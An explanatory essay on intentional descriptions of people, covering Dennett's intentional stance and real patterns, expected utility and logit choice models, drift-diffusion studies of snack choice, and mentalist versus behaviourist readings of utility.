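# How much detail a model of a person can hold while still describing beliefs and desires

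## What does it mean to describe a person by beliefs and desires, and what counts as detail?

An intentional description describes what someone does in terms of what that person believes and wants. People routinely explain and predict each other's behavior this way, which philosophers call folk psychology. Economists, psychologists and computer scientists have built mathematical models of people that also use beliefs and desires. Adding detail about the person to such a model often makes its predictions more accurate, but it can also leave nothing in the model that corresponds to a belief or a desire.

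At four in the afternoon, an office worker named Mina leaves her desk, passes a bowl of apples and opens a cupboard to look for biscuits. A physicist could in principle describe this as a vast number of atoms moving under the laws of physics. A neuroscientist might describe a mechanism in which hunger signals reach the brain, some process there compares the two foods until one is far enough ahead, and the muscles carry out the result. A colleague would say that Mina wants a biscuit and believes there are some in the cupboard.

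### Three stances

In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) named three approaches to prediction, using a chess computer as his example. A player taking the physical stance predicts the computer's next move from its actual physical state and the laws of nature, by tracing the electrical energy through its circuits. A player taking the design stance follows the program's instructions and assumes that every part works as designed. A player taking the intentional stance works out the best move, given the aim of the game and the information the computer has, and expects the computer to make it. By 1971 the best chess programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the physical or design stance.

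The account of Mina's brain as a comparing process belongs to the design stance, since it describes what the parts do and leaves their physical make-up open. It is compatible with her colleague's account. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) develop a mathematical version of Dennett's idea in which a theorist can describe one system in two ways. The theorist can give a mechanistic description, positing internal states whose changes produce the behaviour, or can posit a goal and an environment that the system takes itself to be in, such that the behaviour is the best way to reach the goal. They treat these as two kinds of explanation for the same behaviour. On that view, a neuroscientist who finds the mechanism behind Mina's walk has not refuted her colleague.

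Dennett (1981), in *True Believers*, set out the intentional stance in steps. The observer decides to treat the thing as a rational agent, then works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose. Finally, the observer predicts that the agent will act to further those desires in the light of those beliefs. "Ought" here refers to what a rational agent in that position would believe and want, not to what is morally right.

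An observer can work out a person's beliefs and desires using everyday rules. People come to know the truths that are within their reach and bear on their interests, so Mina knows where the biscuits are kept but not how many tiles cover the kitchen floor, though she could easily count them. A false belief needs an explanation, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, Mina thinks there are biscuits left because she saw half a packet yesterday, and nobody has told her that someone finished it. The observer starts with basic desires, such as those for food, comfort and the absence of pain, and adds desires for whatever the person believes is a good way to satisfy them. Bizarre or harmful desires, like false beliefs, need a special explanation.

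The recipe starts by assuming perfect rationality and lets the observer revise that assumption downward. In practice, as Dennett had noted ten years earlier, people whose prediction fails first change the beliefs or goals they assign. If Mina walks straight past the cupboard, her colleague will suppose that she has remembered the empty packet, or that she is on a diet, long before concluding that her actions are unrelated to her beliefs and desires. Occasionally observers do stop explaining a person by beliefs and desires. Dennett's example was an asylum attendant whose patient obsessively did the opposite of whatever anyone suggested. The attendant managed the patient by relying on the patient's known patterns of response, which is a kind of design stance.

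This readiness to revise makes the stance usable with ordinary, forgetful people. But an observer who may reassign beliefs and desires after every surprise can account for any single action, so the test of an assignment is whether it predicts the next few actions.

### Beliefs and desires as numbers

Decision theory does the same work with numbers. The philosopher David Lewis regarded it as "the very core of our common-sense theory of persons", a line that Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, quote in a critique of what he built on it. Probabilities stand for beliefs, so that a probability of 0.6 that the cupboard holds biscuits is a degree of confidence. Utilities stand for desires: they are numbers that a modeller attaches to outcomes to represent how strongly the person wants them. The expected utility of an act, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's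 *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines it, is an average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with the probability of each outcome as its weight:

EU(A) = Σ P_A(o) × U(o)

The sum runs over the outcomes o, and P_A(o) is the probability of o if the person does A. Suppose that a biscuit is worth 10 to Mina, an apple straight away 7, and an apple after a wasted trip to the cupboard 5. If she is 60% confident that there are biscuits in the cupboard, going there has an expected utility of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8, which is more than 7, so she goes. If her confidence drops below 40%, she takes the apple straight away instead, although her desires haven't changed. Because the model represents her belief and her desire separately, it predicts what she will do after hearing news of the cupboard, which a bare record of her past choices would not.

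The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone must decide whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. If the utilities are 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for carrying the umbrella and 0 for getting wet, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it at home has 4. If the utilities are instead 8, 4 and 2, which rank the outcomes in the same order, leaving it at home is better, by 4.4 to 4. So the utilities have to represent how much more the person wants one thing than another. Only their zero point and unit are arbitrary, as they are for temperature.

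Many economists treat utilities as only a summary of a person's choices. But Thoma reports in *Folk Psychology and the Interpretation of Decision Theory* that most philosophers who work on decision theory think it can explain choices in the everyday way only if utilities and probabilities stand for states of mind that do not reduce to choice. On the economists' reading, a model could contain many utilities without describing any desires.

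Expected utility ranks Mina's options. To get from the ranking to an action the modeller needs a choice rule, and the simplest one is that she always takes the best option. Real people do not. Someone who faces the same two snacks on Monday and on Tuesday may choose differently, and a model that gives the second choice a probability of zero has failed completely on the day it happens. A common remedy is logit choice, in which better options are more likely but never certain. Wright and Leyton-Brown (2013), in *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games*, give the general formula, which for two options a and b comes to

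P(a) = exp(λ u(a)) / [exp(λ u(a)) + exp(λ u(b))] = 1 / (1 + exp(−λ [u(a) − u(b)]))

The precision, λ, sets how sensitive the person is to differences in utility. The cupboard has a utility of 8 and the apple 7, a difference of 1. At a precision of 0, Mina has a 50% chance of picking either. At a precision of 1, the chance that she takes the better option is 1 / (1 + 0.37), or 73%, and at a precision of 2 it is 1 / (1 + 0.14), or 88%. As λ grows, the chance approaches 100%. The rule also makes mistakes rarer when they lose more utility. If the difference were 3 instead of 1, Mina would take the better option 95% of the time at a precision of 1.

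Precision and desire are hard to separate in this formula. Adding the same amount to every utility changes nothing, but doubling all the utilities has the same effect as doubling λ. Wright and Leyton-Brown point out that this is awkward because the unit of utility is supposed to be arbitrary, but that the rule makes sense if people behave differently when more is at stake. An observer who sees only one set of choices therefore cannot tell a strong preference in a careless person from a weak preference in a careful one.

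### Four kinds of detail

At a precision of 1, Mina takes the worse option 27% of the time, and the model treats this as noise, meaning behaviour it doesn't explain. Some of that noise has causes, such as a skipped lunch or a chance glance at the apples. Modellers add detail mostly to make noise predictable. They can include more parameters, more circumstances or more internal mechanism, or use a finer physical grain, and they often do several of these at once.

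A parameter is a number that the modeller adjusts until the model matches the data. Precision is one example, and according to *Computational Models of Human Decision-Making with Application to the Internet of Everything* (2020), including it usually improves prediction while adding only one number to the model. Separate weights for how much Mina cares about taste and about health would be further parameters. Circumstances are facts about the situation or the person's condition that the model takes as inputs, such as the time since her last meal. Mechanism means the steps that lead from the options to the action.

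An experiment on snacks much like Mina's contains all three. In *Hunger shifts attention and attribute weighting in dietary choice*, March and Gluth (2025) had 70 people choose between pairs of foods, once hungry and once after a protein shake, while a camera tracked their eyes. Each food appeared as a picture with its Nutri-Score, a grade for healthiness. The circumstance made a difference, since people preferred the tastier food in both conditions but somewhat more so when hungry. For the mechanism, March and Gluth used a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence for one option or the other builds up until it reaches a threshold and triggers the choice. Such a model predicts both which option a person chooses and how long the choice takes.

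They then compared eight versions with different parameters, using a score on which lower is better. The plain version scored 69,646. The score fell to 65,561 with a parameter that discounts the value of the food the person is not looking at, and to 65,155 with one that discounts whichever attribute, taste or health, is out of view. Letting the attribute discount differ between taste and health gave the best score, 64,002. But adding a parameter for an initial leaning towards tasty or healthy food worsened the score in all four versions where they tried it, so more detail did not always improve the model.

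Nor does a good fit establish that the mechanism is the right one. Zylberberg, Krajbich and Shadlen (2026), in *Behavioral signatures of post-decisional attention in preferential choice*, examined the idea that looking at a snack boosts its value during the decision. In the standard version, while the person looks at the left-hand snack, the running total x changes at each moment by

d (r_left − θ r_right) + noise

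where r_left and r_right are the person's own earlier ratings of the snacks, d sets the speed, and θ, between 0 and 1, is the discount on the snack out of view. The person takes the left snack when x reaches +1 and the right one when it reaches −1. If this is correct, the last glance should say more about the choice when both snacks are highly rated. In four sets of data it did not. Zylberberg and colleagues suggest that people partly look at a snack because they have already settled on it, though they concede that this does not fully explain why longer looking goes with choosing. Their result puts a question mark over the attention parameters in March and Gluth's best model, which belongs to the same family.

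This mechanism still includes desire, in the two ratings, and it also explains the noise. *Algorithmic Decision Processes* (2023) shows that the threshold in a drift-diffusion model multiplies the difference in value between the options, as precision does in the logit formula. A person with high precision may simply wait for more evidence before acting. *Time will tell* (2018) describes how the model produces variable choices from a fixed utility function, and adds that researchers often interpret the accumulating quantity as a difference between the firing rates of two groups of neurons. The same equation can therefore be part of an intentional description or a mechanical one, depending on what its user takes the symbols to stand for.

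A model can also be more detailed by describing the person in smaller physical parts. This is separate from adding mechanism, since a drift-diffusion model has a good deal of mechanism but no neurons. Scientists have simulated a whole mouse cortex at this finer grain, with almost ten million neurons and 26 billion connections, according to GEN's *Brain simulation*. A human brain has around 86 billion neurons, and a complete map of its connections is far out of reach both technically and economically, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. If someone built such a model of Mina anyway, its variables would be voltages and connection strengths. Anyone who wanted to know whether she was after a biscuit would have to work that out from the simulation, much as her colleague does from watching her.

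### The problem

Charlie Steiner described the difficulty in "The artificial intentional stance", an essay about machines that learn what people want. A model of people has to capture the important detail, but if it holds too much, its user no longer understands people through beliefs and desires. The usual methods of building models don't detect when this has happened. A score like March and Gluth's improves with better predictions and worsens with surplus parameters, but it would be the same whether or not any quantity in the model still represented something the person wants.

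Economists face the problem when they make a model of choice more accurate and still hope to infer people's preferences from it. People who build simulated populations face it when they make their simulated people more lifelike and still need to explain why those people act as they do. AI researchers face it when a machine has to infer a person's desires from their behaviour.

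## Why not always use the most detailed model?

Even if somebody could build a complete physical description of a person, which nobody can, there would be reasons to want a coarser model. If added detail can remove beliefs and desires from a model, a modeller who cares only about prediction could accept that loss, and the ideal model would then be a complete physical description. For Mina and her office, it would predict her walk to the cupboard, her exact route and the creak of the door, without mentioning biscuits.

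### Patterns and compression

Dennett (1991), in *Real Patterns*, asked when a pattern is really in the data and not just imagined by the observer. His example is a picture of 900 dots in ten rows of ninety. Each row alternates ten black dots with ten white ones, so the picture shows five black bars, a pattern he calls bar code. Someone sending the picture to a friend could list the colour of every dot. This list, the bit map, takes 900 bits, one yes-or-no answer per dot, and the same method works for any picture. But the sender could also write "ten rows of ninety, ten black then ten white", which is much shorter. Dennett counts a pattern as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, even if nobody has thought of that description. He adapted this test from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin, who defined a series as random if nothing much shorter than the series can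 reproduce it.

The test does not depend on what people notice. If someone rewrites a slightly noisy version of the picture as a string of digits, each standing for four dots, people can no longer see the bars, but the short description still works.

Noise makes the description longer, because the sender has to add the exceptions. Suppose that each dot has a 1% chance of flipping to the other colour. About nine dots will be wrong, and ten bits are enough to number any one of 900 dots, so a plain list of exceptions takes about 90 bits. A cleverer code does better, since the order of the exceptions doesn't matter. If dots flip with probability p, the lowest possible average cost per dot is a quantity that information theorists call the binary entropy:

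H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p)

Multiplying by 900 gives the cost of the noise for the whole picture.

| Chance that a dot flips | Flipped dots, on average | Cost of the noise in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 73 |
| 10% | 90 | 422 |
| 25% | 225 | 730 |
| 50% | 450 | 900 |

The rule for the bars adds a few dozen bits to each of these. At 25% noise, the description is still over 100 bits shorter than the bit map, and people can still see the bars. At 50%, each dot is equally likely to be black or white. Listing the exceptions alone then takes as many bits as the bit map, so including the rule for the bars only makes the description longer. Dennett printed one such picture with the same program as the others, and by his test it contains no bar code.

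McAllister (2011), in *What do patterns in empirical data tell us about the structure of the world?*, denies that noise can destroy a pattern. He argues that any set of data exhibits every possible pattern, each with its own amount of noise, and that the amount of noise does not affect whether a pattern is evidence of a structure in the world. He concludes that the world contains all possible structures. This conclusion is hard to accept, and it would leave a modeller no reason to prefer one description of Mina to another.

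A belief-desire model can shorten a record of behaviour, as the bar code shortens a picture. A bare list of 100 of Mina's choices between the cupboard and the apple takes 100 bits. If she follows the logit rule with a precision of 1, she chooses the better option 73% of the time, and a good code can record the 100 choices in about 84 bits. At a precision of 2, it takes about 53 bits.

A fair count also includes the length of the model. Gładziejewski (2025), in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction of the manifest image*, connects Dennett's idea to minimum description length, a principle that favours the model with the smallest total when its own length is added to the length of whatever it leaves unexplained. Extra detail shortens the unexplained part but lengthens the model, so by this measure a modeller should stop adding parameters when the next one would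 add more bits than it saves. March and Gluth scored their models of snack choice in a similar way.

### Jones and Brown

Dennett imagined two people, Jones and Brown, who bet on the next dot in a noisy series. Jones bets on a simple pattern, such as a bar code, and allows for many errors. Brown has found a further pattern in what Jones treats as noise, and his more complicated system fails only 5% of the time. Brown tells Jones that Brown's pattern is more real and that Jones's is a mere appearance. Jones replies that he would be broke if his pattern were an illusion, and that he is getting just as rich as Brown with much less work.

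Suppose that Jones is wrong 25% of the time. Over 900 dots, encoding his errors takes 730 bits, and encoding Brown's takes 258. Brown's total description is therefore shorter if his rule is less than 472 bits longer than Jones's. With more dots, Brown's rule could be longer still and his total description would remain shorter, so the amount of detail worth including grows with the amount of data.

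Gamblers also have to work out their bets in time to place them. If a correct bet wins £1 and a wrong one loses £1, Jones makes 50p per bet on average and Brown makes 90p. But if Brown's calculations are so slow that he places five bets while Jones places ten, Jones earns £5 on average and Brown £4.50. Now suppose that the series and the two patterns stay the same, but a wrong bet loses £5. Jones then loses 50p per bet on average, while Brown makes 70p.

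Dennett thought evolution had settled many such trade-offs. In an example he borrowed from the philosopher William Wimsatt, a bird that eats insects tracks them one at a time, while an anteater averages over a patch of ground full of ants. Scientists make similar choices deliberately. Engineers use Newton's mechanics for most purposes, although Einstein's is more accurate, and economists often treat traders as perfectly rational and perfectly informed, even though this produces many errors.

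### When the physical model is perfect

Dennett tested whether coarse patterns are useful only to people who can't calculate fast enough, as these examples might suggest. He used the Game of Life, a toy universe that the mathematician John Conway invented. It is a grid of square cells, each on or off and each with eight neighbours. At every tick, a cell with exactly two neighbours on stays as it is, a cell with exactly three comes on or stays on, and every other cell goes off. This rule is the grid's entire physics, with no noise or hidden parts, so anyone who applies it carefully can predict every future state perfectly.

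Yet people who watch the grid soon start to talk about gliders, five-cell shapes that travel diagonally, and eaters, which destroy gliders that run into them. Predicting what a glider will do is riskier than applying the physical rule, since stray debris can break the glider, but it is much quicker. Such pieces can in principle be combined into a general-purpose computer. William Poundstone, who wrote a book on the game, estimated that a self-copying version would need about ten trillion cells. Such a computer could play chess, and an observer who realised it was doing so could predict the future of the grid by working out a good move, instead of calculating trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of ticks.

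The physical rule of this universe fits into one sentence, and any account of chess is longer. The advantage of describing the system as a chess player is that it takes less calculation, which a count of bits doesn't measure.

Ten years earlier, in *True Believers*, Dennett had also set aside the difficulty of calculation. The philosopher Robert Nozick had described to him Martians so intelligent that they could predict people from physics alone. They would see Wall Street as a vast cloud of particles, and could predict, days in advance, the ink marks that would record the closing level of the Dow Jones index. Nozick objected that, to such beings, humans might not be believers at all.

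Dennett replied by imagining a prediction contest between a Martian and an Earthling, who watch a Mrs Gardner answer the telephone. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells the caller to buy a bottle of wine on the way. The Earthling predicts that a car will stop outside within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian predicts the same thing, but only after tracing an enormous number of events, including the car slowing at a junction five miles away and so avoiding a crash. To a Martian who knew nothing of beliefs and desires, the Earthling's success would look like magic.

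The Martian gets everything right, so what it lacks is less obvious. Dennett answered with the example of a stockbroker who telephones an order for 500 shares in General Motors. The Martian foresees the exact movements of the broker's fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. If the Martian doesn't know that, it has missed a fact about the market. Dennett held that this pattern is visible only from the intentional stance.

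The Martian could calculate these alternatives too, by rerunning the afternoon with different fingers and finding the same closing prices. But it would then need to separate the reruns that change the market from those that don't, and the useful way to do that is to check whether somebody ordered 500 shares in General Motors. A Martian that sorts them this way has found the Earthling's pattern. So Dennett has a good case that anyone who used a perfect physical model only to predict particular events would miss something. It is harder to conclude from this that beliefs and desires are the best coarse description available.

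### Rival patterns

The philosopher Paul Churchland was an eliminative materialist, meaning he denied that beliefs exist. As Dennett describes his position, Churchland expected neuroscience to discover a pattern so clearly superior that everyone would abandon folk psychology for it, except perhaps in daily life. Yet Churchland had called folk psychology a marvellous intellectual achievement and said that no other theory had surpassed its overall success with human behaviour.

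Dennett granted that neuroscience can explain some of what folk psychology treats as noise. A description of every neuron would have to, because it would be a kind of bit map of the person. But it would be so laborious to use that few people would want it. Its users would gain accuracy, but they would have to do more calculation and accept what he called "a loss of portability". He did not rule out a better general-purpose pattern, but he invited anyone who expected one to discuss odds with him.

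Dennett's reply is strong against someone who wants to replace beliefs with a neuron-by-neuron description, but weaker against a theory with an intermediate level of detail. Churchland's successor to folk psychology would only have to reduce the noise by enough to justify the extra work, as Brown did; it would not have to match the Martians. Dennett recognised that his reply leaves open whether a successor could do this.

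Another philosopher, Jerry Fodor, expected brain research to vindicate folk psychology. He held that beliefs are structures in the brain, which everyday observers see through noise, like a perfect bar code behind a scatter of flipped dots. Dennett answered with a second set of pictures. He scattered black dots around five centres, then repeatedly dropped a window three dots high onto the picture and gave all three dots the colour of the majority. Sharp edges gradually appeared. The result looks much like a noisy bar code and is conveniently described as one, although the process began with blurred clusters rather than bars. Similarly, a description of Mina's beliefs might predict her behaviour well even if no single structure in her brain corresponds to each belief.

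One critic of Dennett's test is Tyler Millhouse, who disputed the idea that a high-level model is a compressed version of the fine-grained behaviour of what it describes. In *Compressibility and the Reality of Patterns* (2022), he argued that how data scientists work does not fit this idea and undermines the usual justification for real patterns. Mina's case shows the difficulty. The bar code and its list of exceptions together reproduce every dot, but "Mina wants a biscuit" does not reproduce the position of any atom. It does help to compress a list of her choices, but somebody has already written that list in terms of apples and cupboards.

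According to the Santa Fe Institute's *Really real patterns*, Millhouse also argued that compressibility is not enough because it ignores interpretation. Somebody has to match the states of the physical thing to the terms of the model. With a long enough key, a person could read a rock as a chess player by pairing each of its successive states with a move from a real game. The moves would show a pattern, but the pattern would come entirely from the key. Millhouse therefore proposed asking how short a program could do the matching. A very short one is enough to read Mina's walk to the cupboard as a choice of biscuits. In *True Believers*, Dennett had already excluded a similar case, a lectern whose only desire is to stay where it is, because that description predicts nothing people didn't already know. Millhouse's test gives a more general reason to exclude such cases, and it further limits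 how loosely a modeller can use the words "belief" and "desire".

### Trying models on new cases

Economists have measured something close to portability. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, reports that machine-learning methods can now predict bargaining outcomes, choices under uncertainty, and people's future jobs and wages better than classic economic models do. But most such comparisons test a method on new data from the same source it learned from. Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models*, examined what happens when the test data come from a different source.

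They collected data on 44 groups of people from 14 earlier papers, one of which covered 30 countries. The people had stated their certainty equivalents for lotteries with two possible prizes. A certainty equivalent is the sure sum that someone values as much as the lottery, so a person indifferent between a sure $3 and a 50% chance of $10 has a certainty equivalent of $3 for that lottery.

Andrews and colleagues compared two economic models with two general-purpose algorithms. Their version of expected utility has one adjustable number, which sets how quickly extra money loses its value. Prospect theory, a model of risky choice in which people also distort probabilities, has up to four. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts lotteries by yes-or-no questions about their prizes and probabilities. Kernel regression averages the answers in its training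 data, with more weight on those for similar lotteries. Neither algorithm includes any assumption about how people choose.

Within a single group, the algorithms did slightly better. Each algorithm had a lower error than both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The average error was 1.06 times the random forest's for prospect theory and 1.21 times for expected utility.

Andrews and colleagues then fitted each model to one group and used it to predict another. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of their models reached when fitted directly to the new group, so the best possible score is 1. The middle 90% of scores ran from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.04 to 2.14 for expected utility. For the two algorithms, the random forest and kernel regression, they ran from 1.02 to 6.42 and from 1.02 to 5.33. Both algorithms often did well, and the random forest beat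 prospect theory in about 35% of the pairings. But prospect theory was rarely much worse than the random forest, while the random forest's error was in one case almost 33 times that of prospect theory.

The algorithms' trouble came mainly from unfamiliar lotteries, and little of it from learning quirks of one group that other groups did not share. Andrews and colleagues could test this because nearly all the groups in the 30-country study had answered questions about the same 28 lotteries. When they fitted the models in one country and tested them in another, the errors of all four models covered nearly the same range. When they combined the countries, fitted the models to one lottery and tested them on a different one, the economic models did far better than the algorithms.

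In an example from the paper, the only observation is that someone would accept $3 in place of a 50% chance of $10. Expected utility can fit this exactly, and so can a decision tree that predicts $3 for every lottery. If people in another group value the same lottery at $4, both models are wrong by $1. But for a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11, expected utility predicts just under $11, while the tree still predicts $3.

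More varied training data would therefore help the algorithms. In three of the groups, every lottery offered the same pair of prizes. When Andrews and colleagues trained the models on one of these groups, the random forest's error was on average about 5.5 times that of prospect theory, compared with 1.4 times when they trained on one of the other groups. Training on three groups instead of one also narrowed the gap.

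The economic models carried over better because they relate one lottery to another, and a formula could do that without describing anyone's desires. One such formula subtracts two-fifths of the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the prizes are, from the average prize. This gives exactly $3 for the first lottery and $9.80 for the new one, which is much closer to $11 than the tree's figure. An economist might interpret the subtraction as a dislike of risk, but the formula works without that interpretation. The experiments also tested beliefs very little, since participants knew the probabilities. Andrews and colleagues distinguished economic models from algorithms by whether someone had designed them for a particular kind of problem, not by whether they described states of mind. Their results are good evidence for building structure into a model of a person, but not that the structure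 should consist of beliefs and desires.

### What the model is for

The best model in that study depended on whether the next lottery would be familiar. The right kind of detail varies even more between uses of a model. People model each other to predict behavior, to choose actions, to make precise what they already say about each other, and to understand how the mind works.

Even models used only for prediction need different details depending on what they predict. A caterer who stocks a large company's kitchens needs to know how many biscuits people will eat in a week, and can ignore what any of them believes. The circumstances that affect whether Mina will laugh at a joke are quite different from those that affect whether she will finish a course of antibiotics.

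An accurate model of a person can be a poor guide for choosing actions, because it also reproduces the person's mistakes. A friend who does Mina's shopping by copying her past choices perfectly would repeat the ones she regretted. A patient who wonders what a good doctor would advise wants a doctor's judgement without the slips a real doctor makes at the end of a long shift. Someone building a model for this purpose may therefore leave out a detail because it explains people's mistakes.

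Other uses require parts of a model to correspond to ordinary words. If a law forbids lenders to judge applicants by some characteristic, a lender may need a model with a quantity that represents that characteristic, to check that it doesn't affect the decision. Someone using a model to find out what Mina wants needs part of it to represent wanting, and may have to accept worse predictions as a result.

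Scientists who study how people decide need a causal account of the steps, but they can often accept one that is incomplete or slow to compute. A model of how hunger redirects Mina's attention could be useful to them even if it predicted her next snack no better than the logit rule.

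## What must a formal model contain to attribute beliefs and desires?

A number can be called "utility" without representing what anyone wants. Suppose the caterer who stocks Mina's office gives each snack a number so that the logit rule, with a precision of 1, reproduces what people take. Biscuits get 2 and apples get 1, and the rule correctly predicts that people will choose biscuits 73% of the time. People may like biscuits more, or the apples may be on a high shelf, or half the office may not have noticed them, and the caterer's numbers would be the same in each case.

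Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, contrasts two ways philosophers and economists interpret utilities in decision theory. Mentalists hold that probabilities and utilities are psychologically real, while behaviourists hold that they merely represent a person's preferences. Most behaviourists equate those preferences with patterns of choice.

### Utility as a summary of choices

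The behaviourist reading owes much to the economist Paul Samuelson, who set out in 1938 to analyse what consumers buy without mentioning utility. As Guala explains in *Preferences*, Samuelson needed only the rule that someone who selects one batch of goods over another does not also select the other over the first. Later economists strengthened this consistency rule and worked out how to construct a utility function from a finite list of choices. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck 2024), economists now use such functions to predict choices not yet observed. This approach, called revealed preference theory, need not involve any claims about the mind. "Mina prefers biscuits to apples" can simply mean that she takes biscuits when she could have either.

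The economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer defended a strong version of behaviourism in 2008 under the name "mindless economics". According to Dietrich and List's *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics* (2016), Gul and Pesendorfer held that choices are the only proper evidence for an economic theory, and that two theories with the same implications for choice are equivalent.

The best argument for the behaviourist reading is its generality. Thoma points out that people choose out of habit, on impulse, from a sense of duty or after long thought, and that psychologists disagree about how people choose. Economists have even applied decision theory successfully to rats and pigeons. A model that makes no claim about what happens inside the chooser can cover all these cases if the choices are consistent. If Mina takes a biscuit out of habit on Mondays and after some reflection on Fridays,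 the same utilities describe both choices.

Critics reply that choices don't reveal preferences unless the observer also knows what the person believes. In Guala's example, Tony and Vince both go to Pizza Bella Napoli. Vince likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences. An observer who sees Tony's choice could infer his preference if they knew his beliefs, or his beliefs if they knew his preference, but couldn't infer both from the choice alone.

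Thoma, who defends the behaviourist reading, accepts that modellers must describe the options as the chooser sees them. Tony then chooses between Bella Napoli and the other places he thinks are open, so his choice no longer suggests that he likes Vesuvio less. This preserves the idea that preference is choice, but only if the model includes the chooser's beliefs. An observer who sees Tony and Vince enter the same restaurant therefore cannot tell from that alone which options either of them was choosing between.

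Beck also raises an objection about causes. If a preference for the vegetarian dish is just choosing it, then "she chose it because she preferred it" means that she chose it because she chose it. A behaviourist can still explain a choice by showing how it fits into a wider pattern. The economist Ian Little, whom Thoma quotes, compared this to a map of England, which explains the terrain even though the map-maker drew it from the terrain alone. A map helps a traveller but doesn't show why the hills are where they are, whereas someone who explains Mina's walk by her desire for a biscuit is trying to say why she walked.

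### Utility as a state of mind

Dietrich and List defend the mentalist reading by comparing economics with physics. Physicists cannot see electrons directly, but they accept that electrons exist because their best theories require them. The best theories of economic choice require states that play the role of beliefs, which represent the world to the person, and states that play the role of preferences, which move the person to act. Economists who accept those theories should therefore accept, at least provisionally, that these states are real. A theory can be about something other than its evidence, as when an archaeologist uses broken pots to support a theory about how people lived.

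A behaviourist could answer that the theories work just as well if read as summaries of behaviour. Dietrich and List reply with an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A dinner guest who would take the largest apple at home is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and takes the medium. When only the medium and small apples are offered, the same guest takes the small one. No ranking of the apples alone fits both choices. The guest may be following a rule of politeness, seeking the host's approval, or acting on complicated preferences that depend on what else is in the bowl. These explanations can all fit the same choices, but they differ in what the guest would say if asked and in what they suggest about other situations, such as finding a bowl of apples in an empty room. On a strict behaviourist reading, there is no further question for this evidence to settle.

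Some mentalists have a more demanding idea of preference. Thoma reports that the philosopher Daniel Hausman takes a preference to be a total comparative evaluation, a judgement that one option is better than another once everything relevant is taken into account. Thoma doubts that people make many such judgements. She drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. A model with only two options, coffee and tea, would represent her preferences as inconsistent. To avoid this, the modeller must describe the options in much more detail, such as "tea, on the day of an important meeting, when it isn't the last teabag". But a sleepy person making coffee has probably never formed an attitude to anything so specific.

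Thoma adds that such a preference would explain little even if it existed. If a child swaps one picture card for another and an adult asks why, "Because I preferred it" doesn't help, since the adult wants to know whether the new card is prettier or completes a set. Everyday explanations refer to general desires like these, which apply in many situations, whereas the utilities and probabilities in a standard model attach to the detailed options. Thoma concludes that decision theory helps with everyday explanation only indirectly, by organising a person's choices so that an observer can infer from the pattern that the person likes coffee and wants to be calm in meetings.

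Beck defends functionalism, the view that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, against the argument from generality. A functionalist can also leave the inner workings open, because habit and reflection may both play the role of a preference. Thoma's point about general desires is harder to answer, but it applies mainly to models that give each complete option a single utility. March and Gluth's model of snack choice has separate terms for taste and health, and a person can care about taste whatever snacks are available. In this case, the added detail brings the model closer to everyday explanation. Thoma herself thinks it would be fruitful to extend decision theory to show how general desires combine.

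### Between the two readings

Guala rejects both readings. He regards a preference as a disposition, like the fragility of a vase. Calling a vase fragile means that something about it will make it break if dropped, but doesn't specify what. Likewise, a preference is whatever leads someone with certain beliefs to make certain choices. Suppose Tony once fell ill after eating pepperoni pizza. The next time someone offers him one, he feels sick and refuses. Later he remembers the illness and decides against it, and eventually he refuses without thinking. The mechanism is different each time, but his preference is the same.

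Guala doesn't call preferences mental in general, because economists also attribute them to things without human minds. He imagines a hiring committee of three. One member ranks the candidates Smith, Jones, Brown, another ranks them Brown, Smith, Jones, and the last ranks them Jones, Brown, Smith. When the committee votes on two candidates at a time, Smith beats Jones, Jones beats Brown and Brown beats Smith, each by two votes to one. The voting rule causes this circle, and no one's psychology explains it without that rule. Guala's slogan is "Sociology for committees, engineering for robots, and psychology for humans". The committee also shows that something can have preferences without having a utility function, since no assignment of numbers to the candidates can put Smith above Jones, Jones above Brown and Brown above Smith.

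Dietrich and List could also call the committee's preferences mental, in their thin sense of the word. Guala thinks this would make little difference to scientists, since no single theory is likely to explain preferences in people, committees and hermit crabs. The dispute matters less for a model of one person, because Guala agrees that human preferences usually have psychological causes.

According to Dietrich and List, Okasha favours the mentalist reading when a scientist uses decision theory to explain choices, and the behaviourist reading when someone uses it to prescribe them.

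### What Savage proved

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage gave behaviourists a powerful tool by showing how to derive both probabilities and utilities from preferences alone. In his framework, a person chooses between acts, and each act has an outcome in every possible state of the world. For instance, going to the cupboard leads to a biscuit if there are any left, and to an apple after a delay if there are none.

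Savage listed conditions on the person's preferences between acts. She must be able to rank any two acts, and her ranking must not be circular. If two acts have the same outcome in some state, that shared outcome must not affect which act she prefers. Her ranking of outcomes must not change from one state to another, and which of two events she would rather bet on must not depend on the prize. The remaining conditions are more technical. Savage proved that if she meets all the conditions, there are probabilities and utilities such that she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. The probabilities are unique, and the utilities are unique apart from the choice of zero point and unit.

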